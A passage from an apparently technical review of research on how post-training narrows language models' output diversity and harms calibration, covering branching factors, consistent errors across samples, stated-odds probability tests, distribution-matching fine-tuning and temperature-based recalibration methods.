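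The paper concludes that a model narrows its options by conditioning on its own text, and that post-training sets the level and speed of this narrowing. But the random tokens used for comparison are incoherent as well as not written by the model, so coherent text by another writer would be a better control.

A second experiment used coherent text. The model received a task, a plan and a message about what had just happened, such as a cart blocking a warehouse robot's route. The branching factor was higher after messages that disrupted the plan than after messages that reported normal progress, though the difference was smaller in heavily aligned models. Unexpected information can therefore widen the range of continuations again, at least for a while.

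Reply length doesn't explain the low branching factors of reasoning models either. Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had lower branching factors on MMLU than ordinary aligned Llama models at every length compared.

### Steering towards paths the base model already had

Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's continuations were already predictable. Suppose a base model's next tokens have an average entropy of 0.5 nats after "Sure" and 2 nats after any other opening. If the model opens 5 per cent of its replies with "Sure", its average entropy is 1.93 nats, which is a branching factor of 6.9. If post-training raises that share to 95 per cent and changes nothing else, the average entropy falls to 0.58 nats and the branching factor to 1.8.

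Sharpening alone would not do this, because it makes an unlikely opening even rarer. The hypothesis is closer to a change in what He and colleagues call the format factor, in which the model starts its replies differently but its probabilities after any given start stay the same.

In a test of this idea, the base version of Llama 3 70B wrote replies, and the much smaller aligned Llama 3 8B supplied one word whenever the base model's most probable token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. On MMLU it dropped more slowly, but still considerably.

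The experiment shows that a few words from an aligned model can narrow a base model's output without changing its weights, but not that post-training works this way. Testing this would require giving the base and aligned models the same partial replies and checking whether their next-token probabilities match.

The branching factor might have dropped for other reasons. The small model supplied words where the base model was most uncertain, so it settled the choices that contributed most to the entropy. Some of those words may have conveyed part of the answer as well as a style. A fairer test would supply only stock openings and compare them with equally long openings written by the base model.

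The steering hypothesis also does little to explain overconfidence. Worked examples steer a base model into a narrow answer format too, but He and colleagues found that these examples improved the model's calibration.

### Narrow wording and overconfident answers

The entropy of a reply has two parts, one for the answer and one for how the model words it:

$$H(\text{reply}) = H(\text{answer}) + H(\text{wording}\mid\text{answer})$$

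In the earlier example about the capital of France, entropy fell only because the wording became less varied. The branching factor would count this as narrowing, even though the model was no more confident in its answer.

In long replies, the model's uncertainty about the answer barely affects the branching factor. A 100-token reply with a factor of 1.3 has an entropy of about 26 nats, while a choice between four options contributes at most 1.39 nats. If the model went from complete uncertainty over the options to complete certainty, with no change in its wording, the factor would fall only from 1.30 to 1.28.

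Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the factor doesn't account for meaning. They find that it predicts how much a model's accuracy varies between samples, but only among models of similar size. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning both have a factor of 1.23, yet the standard deviation for single sampled answers was 27.1 for the smaller model and 14.3 for the larger.

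The Zephyr models allow a more direct comparison of narrowing and calibration. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten replies to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped replies with similar spelling. The average number of groups was 9.28 for the base model, 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO. The range of replies narrowed by about the same amount at both stages, but only DPO clearly harmed calibration in the tests by He and colleagues and in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different questions.

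Liu attributes the loss of diversity to DPO, because the share of questions on which all ten replies fell into one group rose from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent at that stage. But the average number of groups doesn't support singling out DPO.

### When every sample agrees

Agreement among repeated samples is a common measure of confidence, but it is only as reliable as the model's calibration over answers. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer 70 per cent of the time, and that answer is right 70 per cent of the time. If post-training raises the answer's probability to 95 per cent without changing accuracy, the chance that ten samples all give it rises from 3 to 60 per cent, although it is still right only 70 per cent of the time. Taking more samples doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the 95 per cent.

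In Liu's tests, all ten replies from the base Qwen3 14B fell into one group on 1.0 per cent of questions, compared with 28.5 per cent for the aligned version. Agreement among replies cannot help detect errors on these questions, because it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

The 28.5 per cent rate depends heavily on the model and the method. It was 5.5 per cent for an aligned Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0 per cent for an aligned Mistral 7B. In a smaller test of Qwen3 14B, it fell from 32 to 8 per cent when the limit on replies rose from 40 to 200 tokens, partly because longer texts are less likely to have similar spelling. Liu also used compressed versions of the models. Grouping replies by spelling can put different answers in the same group or paraphrases in different ones.

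The same work provides evidence on whether raising the temperature restores a base model's range, as the sharpening view predicts. With five replies to each of 50 questions, the share of questions whose replies all fell into a single group dropped from 62 per cent at a temperature of 0.3 to 38 per cent at 1.5. That is still far above the base model's 1 per cent, but the temperatures tested may have been too low, since Kadavath and colleagues needed 2.5 to correct their model.

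Agreement among samples is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right in some commercial models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) pooled the work of 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 answers to each question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's average agreement was 0.89, but its most common answer was right only 48 per cent of the time. In 77 per cent of cases, at least 80 per cent of its samples agreed, and the shared answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases.

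The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had lower self-agreement (0.82) and slightly higher accuracy (52 per cent). An exploratory check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, suggested the same pattern. Ding notes that preference training could produce this pattern but does not claim to have found the cause, and the study had no base models for comparison. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the most common answer from 50 to 29 per cent.

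Larger models do not necessarily make fewer errors of this kind. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the questions on which an aligned model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, these consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as the models grew, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer.

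Tan and colleagues then tested how well several measures separated each kind of error from right answers in four models. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled replies differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. On consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse. Token probabilities did little better, at 0.46 to 0.63. P(True) reached 0.68 to 0.75 on trivia but only 0.53 to 0.66 on science questions.

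Written reasoning can make wrong answers agree more often even when the weights stay the same. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, sampling eight answers to each problem. His measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number of those that give answer $a$. For example, if the wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15, then $C$ is 0.4. Turning reasoning on raised the average $C$ in all ten combinations of model size and test. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA.

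Reasoning also made the models more accurate. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent. Users would therefore see fewer wrong answers, but repeating a question would be less likely to reveal the errors that remain.

Asking a different model can expose some consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. Different models' errors are not fully independent, though. Ding found that the two smaller Claude models and GPT models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

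## Whether probabilities match chances stated in the prompt

A narrow range of outputs is a fault only if the outputs should vary more, and for most prompts nobody knows how much they should vary. When a prompt states the odds, the correct probabilities are known. For the bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, the model should give each colour a probability of about one half.

Such prompts are a cleaner test than exam questions. The text fixes the right probability for each prompt, so one can check each prediction individually instead of in batches. The test requires no answer key and very little knowledge, but the model has to do some arithmetic to turn 17 and 99 into probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85. Nearly even odds, as with the marbles, avoid most of that difficulty.

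### Marbles, trees and random numbers

Lovering and colleagues, who supplied the marble example, wrote templates and filled them with different numbers and options. Their colour set has 165,000 problems about picking marbles, shirts or cans of paint at random. It uses 55 pairs of colours, each in both orders. The 33,600 word problems put the same numbers into a short story, such as lightning striking one tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. The remaining 4,500 problems ask for a whole number drawn uniformly from a short interval. A draw from 2 up to but not including 5 should give 2, 3 and 4 a probability of one third each.

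The researchers tested eight open models in base and aligned versions, along with four aligned models from OpenAI. They instructed the aligned models, but not the base models, to match their token probabilities to the numbers in the text. For each option, they added up the probabilities of the common ways of writing it, such as "red" and "Red" with or without a space.

### Mass, distance and entropy

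Probability mass is the total probability a model gives to the valid options. If the model gives each of two colours 0.15 and spreads the rest over words such as "of", the mass is 0.30, which is too low to infer much from it about how the model weights the colours.

The Wasserstein distance compares two distributions by the work needed to turn one into the other, which is the amount of probability that must move multiplied by how far it moves. GPT-4o gave red 0.997 in the marble example, so about 0.495 would have to move from red to blue. The published scores are larger than the amount moved. With two options, they equal the straight-line distance between the model's probabilities $\pi$ and the correct ones $p$:

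$$d = \sqrt{(\pi_1 - p_1)^2 + (\pi_2 - p_2)^2}$$

When both pairs of probabilities sum to one, this score is 1.41 times the probability that has to move from one option to the other for the pairs to match, so GPT-4o's score for the marbles is about 0.70.

Relative entropy here means the model's entropy minus the ideal entropy, although elsewhere the term usually refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For GPT-4o and the marbles, this difference is about −0.97 bits.

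The distance counts probability on words other than the valid options as error, while relative entropy first rescales the valid options to sum to one. If a base model puts a total of 0.38 on purple and white, divided in the correct ratio of 51 to 98, its distance is 0.46, hardly better than the 0.48 for a model that puts everything on white.

### Post-training adds valid answers but removes spread

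On the colour problems, the base models put between 0.30 and 0.54 of their probability on the two colours, while the aligned models put between 0.54 and 1.00 on them. The probability on valid answers also rose for every open model on the word problems. On the number problems, the base models already put 0.82 to 0.96 on valid numbers, and this fell slightly for two of the eight models after post-training.

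At the same time, entropy fell by an average of 0.50 bits on the colour problems, 0.36 on the word problems and 1.19 on the number problems. This left the aligned open models with 47, 42 and 55 per cent of the ideal entropy respectively.

The base models' entropy on the colour problems was 0.02 to 0.13 bits above the ideal. This small gap doesn't show that their probabilities matched the stated chances, because the ideal entropy averages 0.81 bits, and a model that split its probability evenly whatever the stated chances would be only 0.19 bits above that.

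These are results for some of the aligned models on the colour problems, with simple rules for comparison:

| Model or rule | Distance | Relative entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70% on the more numerous colour | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| Random split, never far from even | 0.27 | +0.11 |
| Everything on the more numerous colour | 0.47 | −0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | −0.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.40 | −0.63 |
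| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.51 | −0.67 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.55 | −0.45 |

Always giving 70 per cent to the more numerous colour beat every model tested. That rule has an advantage because the more numerous colour's share averages about 67 per cent in these problems. But an even split, which ignores the numbers and has no such advantage, would also beat every model. Its distance would be about 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the best model, GPT-3.5.

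Entropy alone is not enough to tell whether a model's probabilities match the stated chances. Llama 3.1 8B's entropy is almost right, but its distance from those chances equals GPT-4o's, partly because it gives a fifth of its probability to words other than the colours and partly because it often favours the wrong colour.

On the word problems, no model beat the rule of putting all the probability on the more numerous option. For the OpenAI models, this is partly because they put low total probability on the listed options, only 0.46 for one model.

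The number problems give the best evidence that post-training harmed this kind of calibration. The total probability on valid numbers was high before and after, so the distances are comparable. They rose for all eight open models, from between 0.13 and 0.21 in the base models to between 0.22 and 0.71 in the aligned versions. On the colour problems, the distance fell after post-training for seven of the eight models, but much of that improvement probably comes from the extra probability on valid colours.

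Lovering and colleagues found that the average probability of the most probable number rose from 0.28 in the base models to 0.66 in the aligned ones, where the ideal is 0.23. The base and aligned versions agreed on which number was most probable in only 48 per cent of problems. They would agree in every problem if post-training only sharpened the base model's preferences, and in about 23 per cent if their choices were unrelated. Agreement is a strict test of sharpening, because small changes can reorder nearly equal probabilities and the aligned models had different prompts. Still, the results suggest that post-training both exaggerated existing preferences and created new ones.

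Reading the wrong token can't explain the concentration in models such as Gemma 2 27B, which put practically all their probability on the two colours.

### Colour names and word order

When a model concentrates its probability on one option, the numbers often don't determine which option that is. In the following test, the text always listed 51 items of one colour and then 98 of another. The researchers only exchanged the colour names, so the correct probability for the colour listed first is 0.34 in both columns:

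| Aligned model | Purple first, probability of purple | White first, probability of white |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.687 | 0.027 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.938 | 0.035 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.000 | 0.101 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.999 | 0.951 |

The first three models favour purple whether it is the rarer colour or the commoner one. Yi favours whichever colour comes first.

GPT-4o-mini's choice depends on both the order of the colours and their names. When purple was listed before white, it put most of its probability on purple in all 100 number pairs tested, although half of them had more white. When white was listed first, it nearly always chose the more numerous colour. A single prompt would not reveal this pattern, because the first colour listed is often also the more numerous one. Lovering and colleagues could distinguish the effect of order from the effect of number only because they tested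 every colour pair with the numbers in both orders.

The preferred position differs between models, as it does with the options in exam questions. GPT-4o-mini often chose the option mentioned first, while Llama 3.1 8B often chose the one mentioned second.

The researchers ranked the colours by how much listing each one first improved a model's calibration. They suggest that training data shaped these rankings, since GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's are positively correlated (0.46). But models from the same developer don't always have similar rankings, as GPT-4 Turbo's has a correlation of −0.61 with GPT-4o's.

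The biases persist when the prompts are reworded. The researchers tested three of the aligned models with 500 different introductions to the colour problems and, separately, with 500 new templates. The introductions made no significant difference. The new templates increased the distance slightly for Llama 3.1 8B and by about 0.11 for Yi 1.5 9B.

### How common the numbers are

Some numbers appear much more often in text than others, and a model might respond to a number's frequency instead of its size. Lovering and colleagues counted how often each number appears in Dolma, a public collection of 3 trillion tokens, as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. They correlated the difference in frequency between two numbers with the model's distance from the correct odds.

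On the colour and word problems, base models were worse calibrated when the frequency gap was larger, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.71. The relationship reversed for many aligned models. On the colour problems, the four OpenAI models had correlations between −0.40 and −0.61. The paper describes this reversal as the general pattern after instruction tuning, but the aligned Llama 3.1 8B still had a correlation of 0.57, and several other models showed almost no effect.

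Frequency may not be the cause. Small numbers are generally commoner in text than large ones, so a large frequency gap often means that the numbers themselves are far apart. Suppose a base model splits its probability evenly and an aligned model puts everything on the larger number:

| Numbers in the prompt | Distance, even split | Distance, everything on the larger number |
|---|---|---|
| 98 and 99 | 0.004 | 0.70 |
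| 17 and 99 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

An even split becomes less accurate as the numbers move apart, while choosing the larger number becomes more accurate. These two habits could therefore produce both correlations even if frequency had no effect on the models. In support of this, all five models that the paper describes as tending to choose the larger number have clearly negative correlations on the colour problems.

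### Later runs on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

In later research at the company Kensho, Lovering tested newer OpenAI models and published the results in a web report, *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025). The report is less detailed than the conference paper and gives most of its new results as plots. Each model received 10,000 new colour problems.

The newer models were no better on average, and GPT-4o had the lowest distance of those compared. The models erred in different ways, with GPT-5.2 always putting most of its probability on the more numerous colour and GPT-4.1 mini almost always choosing the colour listed first. GPT-5.1 behaved very differently from GPT-5.2. Individual results changed between runs even with a fixed random seed, but each model's overall pattern was fairly stable.

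OpenAI provides token probabilities for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only when users turn reasoning off. The results therefore don't show how these models would choose after working through the odds in writing.

### Whether an assistant should name the likeliest outcome

GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests the objection that a useful assistant should arguably name the most likely outcome. In draws from 51 purple and 98 white marbles, always guessing white is right most often, and training that rewards correct answers encourages that guess.

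But all five instructions used with the colour and word problems called for tokens calibrated to the numbers or odds in the text, not for a best guess, and two of them described the model as "a perfectly calibrated language model". Ordinary users don't make this request, and post-training gives a model little practice in controlling its own token probabilities. That may explain why the models failed, but it doesn't make their probabilities correct for the task.

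The objection also applies to only some of the errors. Choosing the colour listed first is not a good guess when that colour is rarer. On the number problems, every valid answer is equally likely, so there is no most likely outcome to choose.

Concentrating probability on one answer matters most when many people ask the same question. Lovering and colleagues give the example of a city with hundreds of equally good restaurants. Recommending one is fine for a single visitor, but a model that recommends the same one to everybody harms all the other restaurants.

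People are not good at making random choices either. In a game of 100 rounds, players called heads or tails and tried to stop a simple program from predicting their calls. Random play wins half the rounds. Ten human volunteers won 33 per cent, GPT-3.5 won 40, GPT-4o 36 and GPT-4 Turbo 33. Training on human text therefore gives a model many poor examples of randomness to imitate, but this can't explain why post-training reduced the spread further.

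### Training a model to match a stated distribution

Post-training rarely rewards a model for matching a distribution, so the failure might simply reflect a lack of training. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested this on 12 aligned models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They trained small LoRA add-ons on prompts for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread. They used 1,988 training prompts from 24 families of distributions and kept 12 other families for testing.

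Their soft-target method lists the valid numbers, gives each its correct probability and works out what the next token's probabilities should be at every point. If $s$ is the text written so far and $v$ a possible next token, the target is

$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{\text{total probability of valid numbers that begin with } s \text{ and then } v}{\text{total probability of valid numbers that begin with } s}$$

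Suppose the valid numbers are 12, 15 and 30, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and each digit is a token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with probability 0.5/0.7 (about 0.71) and 5 with probability 0.2/0.7 (about 0.29). Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these targets and the model's probabilities.

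The hard-target method draws numbers from the distribution and applies the ordinary SFT loss to each. The same prompt appears with many different draws, unlike in most SFT data, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution. Each draw gives less information than a full set of targets, and this method used about ten times as many training steps.

To measure sampling error, the researchers drew 1,000 numbers for each test prompt and calculated the Wasserstein distance on the number line. They divided it by the width of the range that holds the middle 90 per cent of the target distribution. The table gives the results on the 12 unseen families. It also shows how many of 100 replies to requests such as "Name a random city" were distinct, and a combined score on five small tests of general ability. Each cell gives the original model, then the soft-target version, then the hard-target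 version:

| Model | Sampling error | Distinct replies | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.246 / 0.097 / 0.116 | 10.9% / 49.1% / 35.9% | 0.682 / 0.719 / 0.722 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 / 0.104 / 0.120 | 5.8% / 40.1% / 30.0% | 0.716 / 0.677 / 0.743 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.168 / 0.196 / 0.186 | 36.4% / 18.8% / 17.9% | 0.480 / 0.463 / 0.461 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.635 / 0.149 / 0.112 | 36.2% / 73.0% / 77.1% | 0.463 / 0.332 / 0.389 |

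Across the 12 models, both methods typically reduced sampling error by a factor of two to four. Baldelli and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods when they gave both the same number of training steps. A few extremely large numbers inflate the errors of some original models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, so the size of the improvement is less certain for those models.

Changing the temperature did not achieve the same result. Even when the researchers chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original model beat the trained versions in only one of the 12 cases, the smallest Qwen3. If post-training had only sharpened well-calibrated probabilities, raising the temperature should have worked much better. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a high temperature also makes invalid replies more common and the base models may never have sampled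 these distributions well.

The training partly carried over to requests with no stated odds. When asked for a random day of the week, the original Qwen3 14B chose Wednesday 80 per cent of the time. After training, the model still gave its most common answer about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for an even choice.

Eight of the 12 models improved with either method on NoveltyBench, which scores answers for both variety and quality. GPT-OSS 20B gave more distinct answers, but its score fell from 3.79 to 2.18 with soft targets. The clearest loss was in school mathematics, where accuracy on GSM8K fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that the models learned to give shorter replies with less reasoning because they were trained on bare numbers.

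The training does not seem to have flattened the models' probabilities everywhere. Of the 12 models trained with soft targets, 11 predicted ordinary text as well as before or better, which would be unlikely if every token's distribution had become too wide.

### Mode collapse and over-dispersion

If training can widen a model's outputs, it can also widen them too far. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure errors in both directions with the collision probability, the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt are identical:

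$$C(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)^2$$

They divide the model's collision probability by that of the target population. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, which they call mode collapse. A ratio below 1 means it varies too much, which they call over-dispersion. For the marbles, the correct collision probability is 0.50 and GPT-4o's is 0.997² + 0.003² = 0.994, so the ratio is 1.99. Like the branching factor, the inverse of the collision probability can serve as an effective number of choices. It is about one for GPT-4o, and the correct value is two.

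Like entropy, collision probability doesn't depend on which outcome is the likelier one, so a ratio of 1 doesn't mean the probabilities are right.

Skobelev and colleagues show that fine-tuning on limited data can err in either direction. Let $p$ be the target distribution and $q$ the fine-tuned model's, which varies with the training sample. If $b$ is the difference between the average $q$ and $p$, then

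$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \text{variance of } q + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b$$

The first two terms can't be negative. If the target is an even split and half the training runs give 0.60 and 0.40 while the other half give the reverse, the average matches the target, but each model has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. The last term can be negative and outweigh the other two. If the target is 0.90 and 0.10 and every run gives 0.70 and 0.30, the squared bias adds 0.08 but the last term subtracts 0.32. The model's collision probability is then 0.58 instead of 0.82, so it is over-dispersed.

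They also prove that the gap in collision probability is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model. A model that learns the target distribution must therefore produce the right amount of variation. But the bound is loose. If the target gives two outcomes 0.50 each and the model gives them 0.60 and 0.40, the bound is 0.14 and the actual gap is 0.02. For long replies such as computer programs, the bound may be too large to rule out any gap.

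In one experiment, four small aligned models answered questions from three large opinion surveys as if they belonged to a particular demographic group, and the target was the spread of that group's real answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios from 1.61 to 2.92, while Qwen3.5 2B was already close to 1. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 per cent of 1 on all three surveys. The improvement held when the models were compared with respondents left out of the training data.

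Small amounts of training could move the ratio further from 1. On one survey, Qwen3.5 2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to as much as 2.22 before returning to 1. This fits the theory, since models trained on few examples can vary widely from one sample to the next, and that variance makes collisions more common.

The collision ratio can look right even when the answers are wrong, so the researchers also compared the full distributions. The median share of misplaced probability fell from 32–76 per cent before fine-tuning to 6–11 per cent afterwards. The models had therefore learned much of what people answered, as well as how much their answers varied.

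Over-dispersion appeared when the same models wrote computer programs. Exact repeats are rare in programs, so the researchers instead scored how similar the programs were in structure. Compared with accepted human solutions, the two Gemma models' programs were too alike and the two Qwen models' too varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four models. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1. However, the human programs had passed the tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so mistakes may explain some of the extra variety.

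### Stated chances and correct answers

Neither training study shows that matching a distribution improves calibration to correctness. Baldelli and colleagues measured accuracy on exam questions but not whether the models' confidence matched that accuracy. Skobelev and colleagues compared the models with the people they were imitating, using survey questions about values, which have no right answers.

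The collision ratio would be misleading on an exam, where the spread should come from the limits of what the model knows rather than from disagreement among people, as it does in a survey. A question with one correct answer has a target collision probability of 1. If a model gives one of two options 0.75 and is right 75 per cent of the time, it is perfectly calibrated to correctness, but its collision probability is 0.625. It would therefore count as over-dispersed, and raising the ratio to 1 would require complete certainty.

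Training on random numbers might still help, because it teaches a model to put less probability on its top answer. But exam questions don't include the chance that the model is wrong, so the model would have to estimate it, which the training doesn't require. If the model just spread its probability more widely on every question, its overconfidence would fall at first and could then turn into underconfidence. Measuring ECE on the same exam questions before and after the training would show whether this happens.

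## Whether corrected probabilities can be trusted

Attempts to correct an aligned model's probabilities also test the three views of what went wrong. If post-training only sharpened the probabilities, a temperature fitted on one task should restore calibration on others. If it also changed which options the model favours, the same temperature should work on some tasks and fail on others. If the probabilities of option letters are the wrong measure of confidence, asking the model how confident it is might work better than any rescaling of them.

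A correction can lower ECE without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. It may also work only on the kind of question used to fit it.

### Five examples per task

He and colleagues compared four corrections on Llama-2-Chat 70B. To imitate practical conditions, He and colleagues allowed only five example questions for each task.

The simplest correction was the fixed temperature of 2.5 from Kadavath and colleagues, which needs no examples. The second was a temperature chosen to maximize the probability of the right letters in the five examples. The third, kernel density estimation, replaces the model's confidence with an estimate of how often the model is right at similar confidence levels. It turns each example's confidence into a small bell curve, adds up the curves for right and wrong answers separately, and compares the two totals.

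The fourth correction, which He and colleagues proposed, ignores whether the aligned model's answers are right. It looks for the temperature that brings the aligned model's probabilities closest to the base model's:

$$\min_{T}\;\sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p^{\text{base}}(y\mid x_i)\,\middle\|\,p^{\text{aligned}}_{T}(y\mid x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example question, $y$ is an option letter and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers put the five examples in all 120 orders and compared the models on the last question in each order, so the base model always had four worked examples to learn the format from.

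Knowing whether a model got five questions right or wrong gives little information about how overconfident it is. A model with 70 per cent accuracy gets all five right about 17 per cent of the time, and the best-fitting temperature is then close to zero, which pushes the model's probabilities towards complete certainty. The base model's probabilities give more information because each question supplies a probability for every option letter.

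He and colleagues published the ECE for each of the 57 MMLU subjects, correcting each subject with five examples of its own. Averaging those values gives:

| Correction | Average ECE | Subjects with a higher ECE than before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | – |
| Fixed temperature of 2.5 | 11.2% | 15 |
| Temperature fitted to five answers | 15.0% | 23 |
| Kernel density estimation | 23.2% | 39 |
| Temperature matched to the base model | 9.6% | 8 |

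Many subjects have only a few hundred questions or fewer, so some of the remaining error is noise.

The fixed temperature lowered ECE from 31.3 to 7.7 per cent on professional law but raised it from 7.2 to 23.5 per cent on jurisprudence. This suggests that the probabilities were not all sharpened by the same factor.

Across the seven tasks, the temperatures matched to the base model were 1.25 for OpenbookQA, 1.29 for HellaSwag, 1.33 for IMDB, 2.27 for MMLU, 2.85 for LogiQA, 3.05 for TruthfulQA and 3.62 for CivilComments. With two options, the lowest temperature reduces a probability of 0.95 to 0.91, and the highest reduces it to 0.69.

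Matching the base model was the only correction that improved calibration on all seven tasks. However, each task had its own temperature, so only the fixed temperature was a test of whether a correction carries over to new tasks. None of the temperatures could improve discrimination much, because rescaling hardly changes which answers the model is most confident in.

### When the base and aligned models disagree

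*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, by Beier Luo and colleagues, addresses a weakness in matching the aligned model's confidence to the base model's. Suppose that on a two-option question the base model gives A 0.60 and B 0.40, while the aligned model gives B 0.95. The base model's 0.40 is a poor target for the aligned model's confidence in B, because post-training may have changed the answer for good reason.

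The fitting procedure also fails on such a question. Raising the temperature moves B's probability towards 0.50 but never below it, so the best match to 0.40 is an infinite temperature. A few questions like this can push the temperature for the whole task too high and make the model underconfident.

Luo and colleagues state this result for any number of options, but it is guaranteed only for two. With four options, a finite temperature can still fit best if the base model's most probable option is a close second in the aligned model, far ahead of the other two.

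Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same letter. It doesn't need the correct answers. The same problem may have inflated some of the temperatures that He and colleagues found. On TruthfulQA, for example, part of the temperature of 3.05 may come from changed answers.

DACA worked about as well as a temperature fitted with correct answers. For Gemma 3 12B on MMLU, DACA reduced average ECE to 8.6 per cent, and the fitted temperature reduced it to 9.7 per cent. DACA may have matched the labelled method partly because MMLU has few labelled questions per subject for fitting. Averaging over option orders, without a temperature, left an ECE of 13.9 per cent.

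The base model can come from a different developer than the aligned model. Using the base version of Gemma 3 12B, the researchers lowered GPT-4o's ECE on the medical test MedMCQA from 21.2 to 7.0 per cent. They also corrected Qwen2.5 32B's P(True) on TruthfulQA, lowering ECE from 31.0 to 5.2 per cent.

Questions that two models agree on are probably easier than average, so a temperature fitted on them may leave the aligned model overconfident on the rest. DACA also used a separate temperature for each MMLU subject, so these results don't show that one temperature works on unseen tasks.

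The most useful evidence for the three views comes from one Llama 3.1 8B model at successive training stages. These are its results on MedMCQA:

| Stages completed | ECE before | ECE after DACA | Brier score before | Brier score after DACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT, DPO | 25.1% | 5.4% | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 25.2% | 6.0% | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO made calibration much worse, while RLVR barely changed it. After temperature correction, the Brier scores were almost identical. The Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the correction seems to have undone nearly all the damage from DPO on this test. That favours the sharpening view, unless higher accuracy after DPO hid a loss in that separation.

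Luo and colleagues also found that answers above a confidence threshold were more often right after correction. This doesn't show that the corrected probabilities are better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because raising the temperature lowers confidence in all the answers, so fewer pass the same threshold. Raising the threshold and leaving the probabilities alone could give nearly the same improvement.

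### A temperature on an unseen test

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a temperature carries over to other questions. They calibrated four aligned models on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenbookQA, then tested the models on other questions from those sets and on ARC-Challenge, which they had not used for calibration.

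Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which is based on their explanation of the overconfidence. If 70 per cent of people prefer one response to another, a model that matched their preferences would choose it 70 per cent of the time, but preference training often pushes this share much higher, which is called preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, so the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

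CFT is further supervised fine-tuning on questions with known answers, with the loss covering only the answer. According to Xiao and colleagues, this greatly reduces confidence in wrong answers and slightly increases confidence in right ones. These are the ECE values for the chosen option:

| Model | Same sets: original | Same sets: temperature | Same sets: CFT | ARC: original | ARC: temperature | ARC: CFT |
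|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

For Llama and Vicuna, the temperature reduced ECE on ARC by at least as large a share as on the original sets, as the sharpening view predicts. For OLMo 2 and Mistral, it removed more than half of the error on the original sets but only 12 and 25 per cent on ARC. Sharpening by a single factor can't explain both results, though it may be a reasonable approximation for some models.

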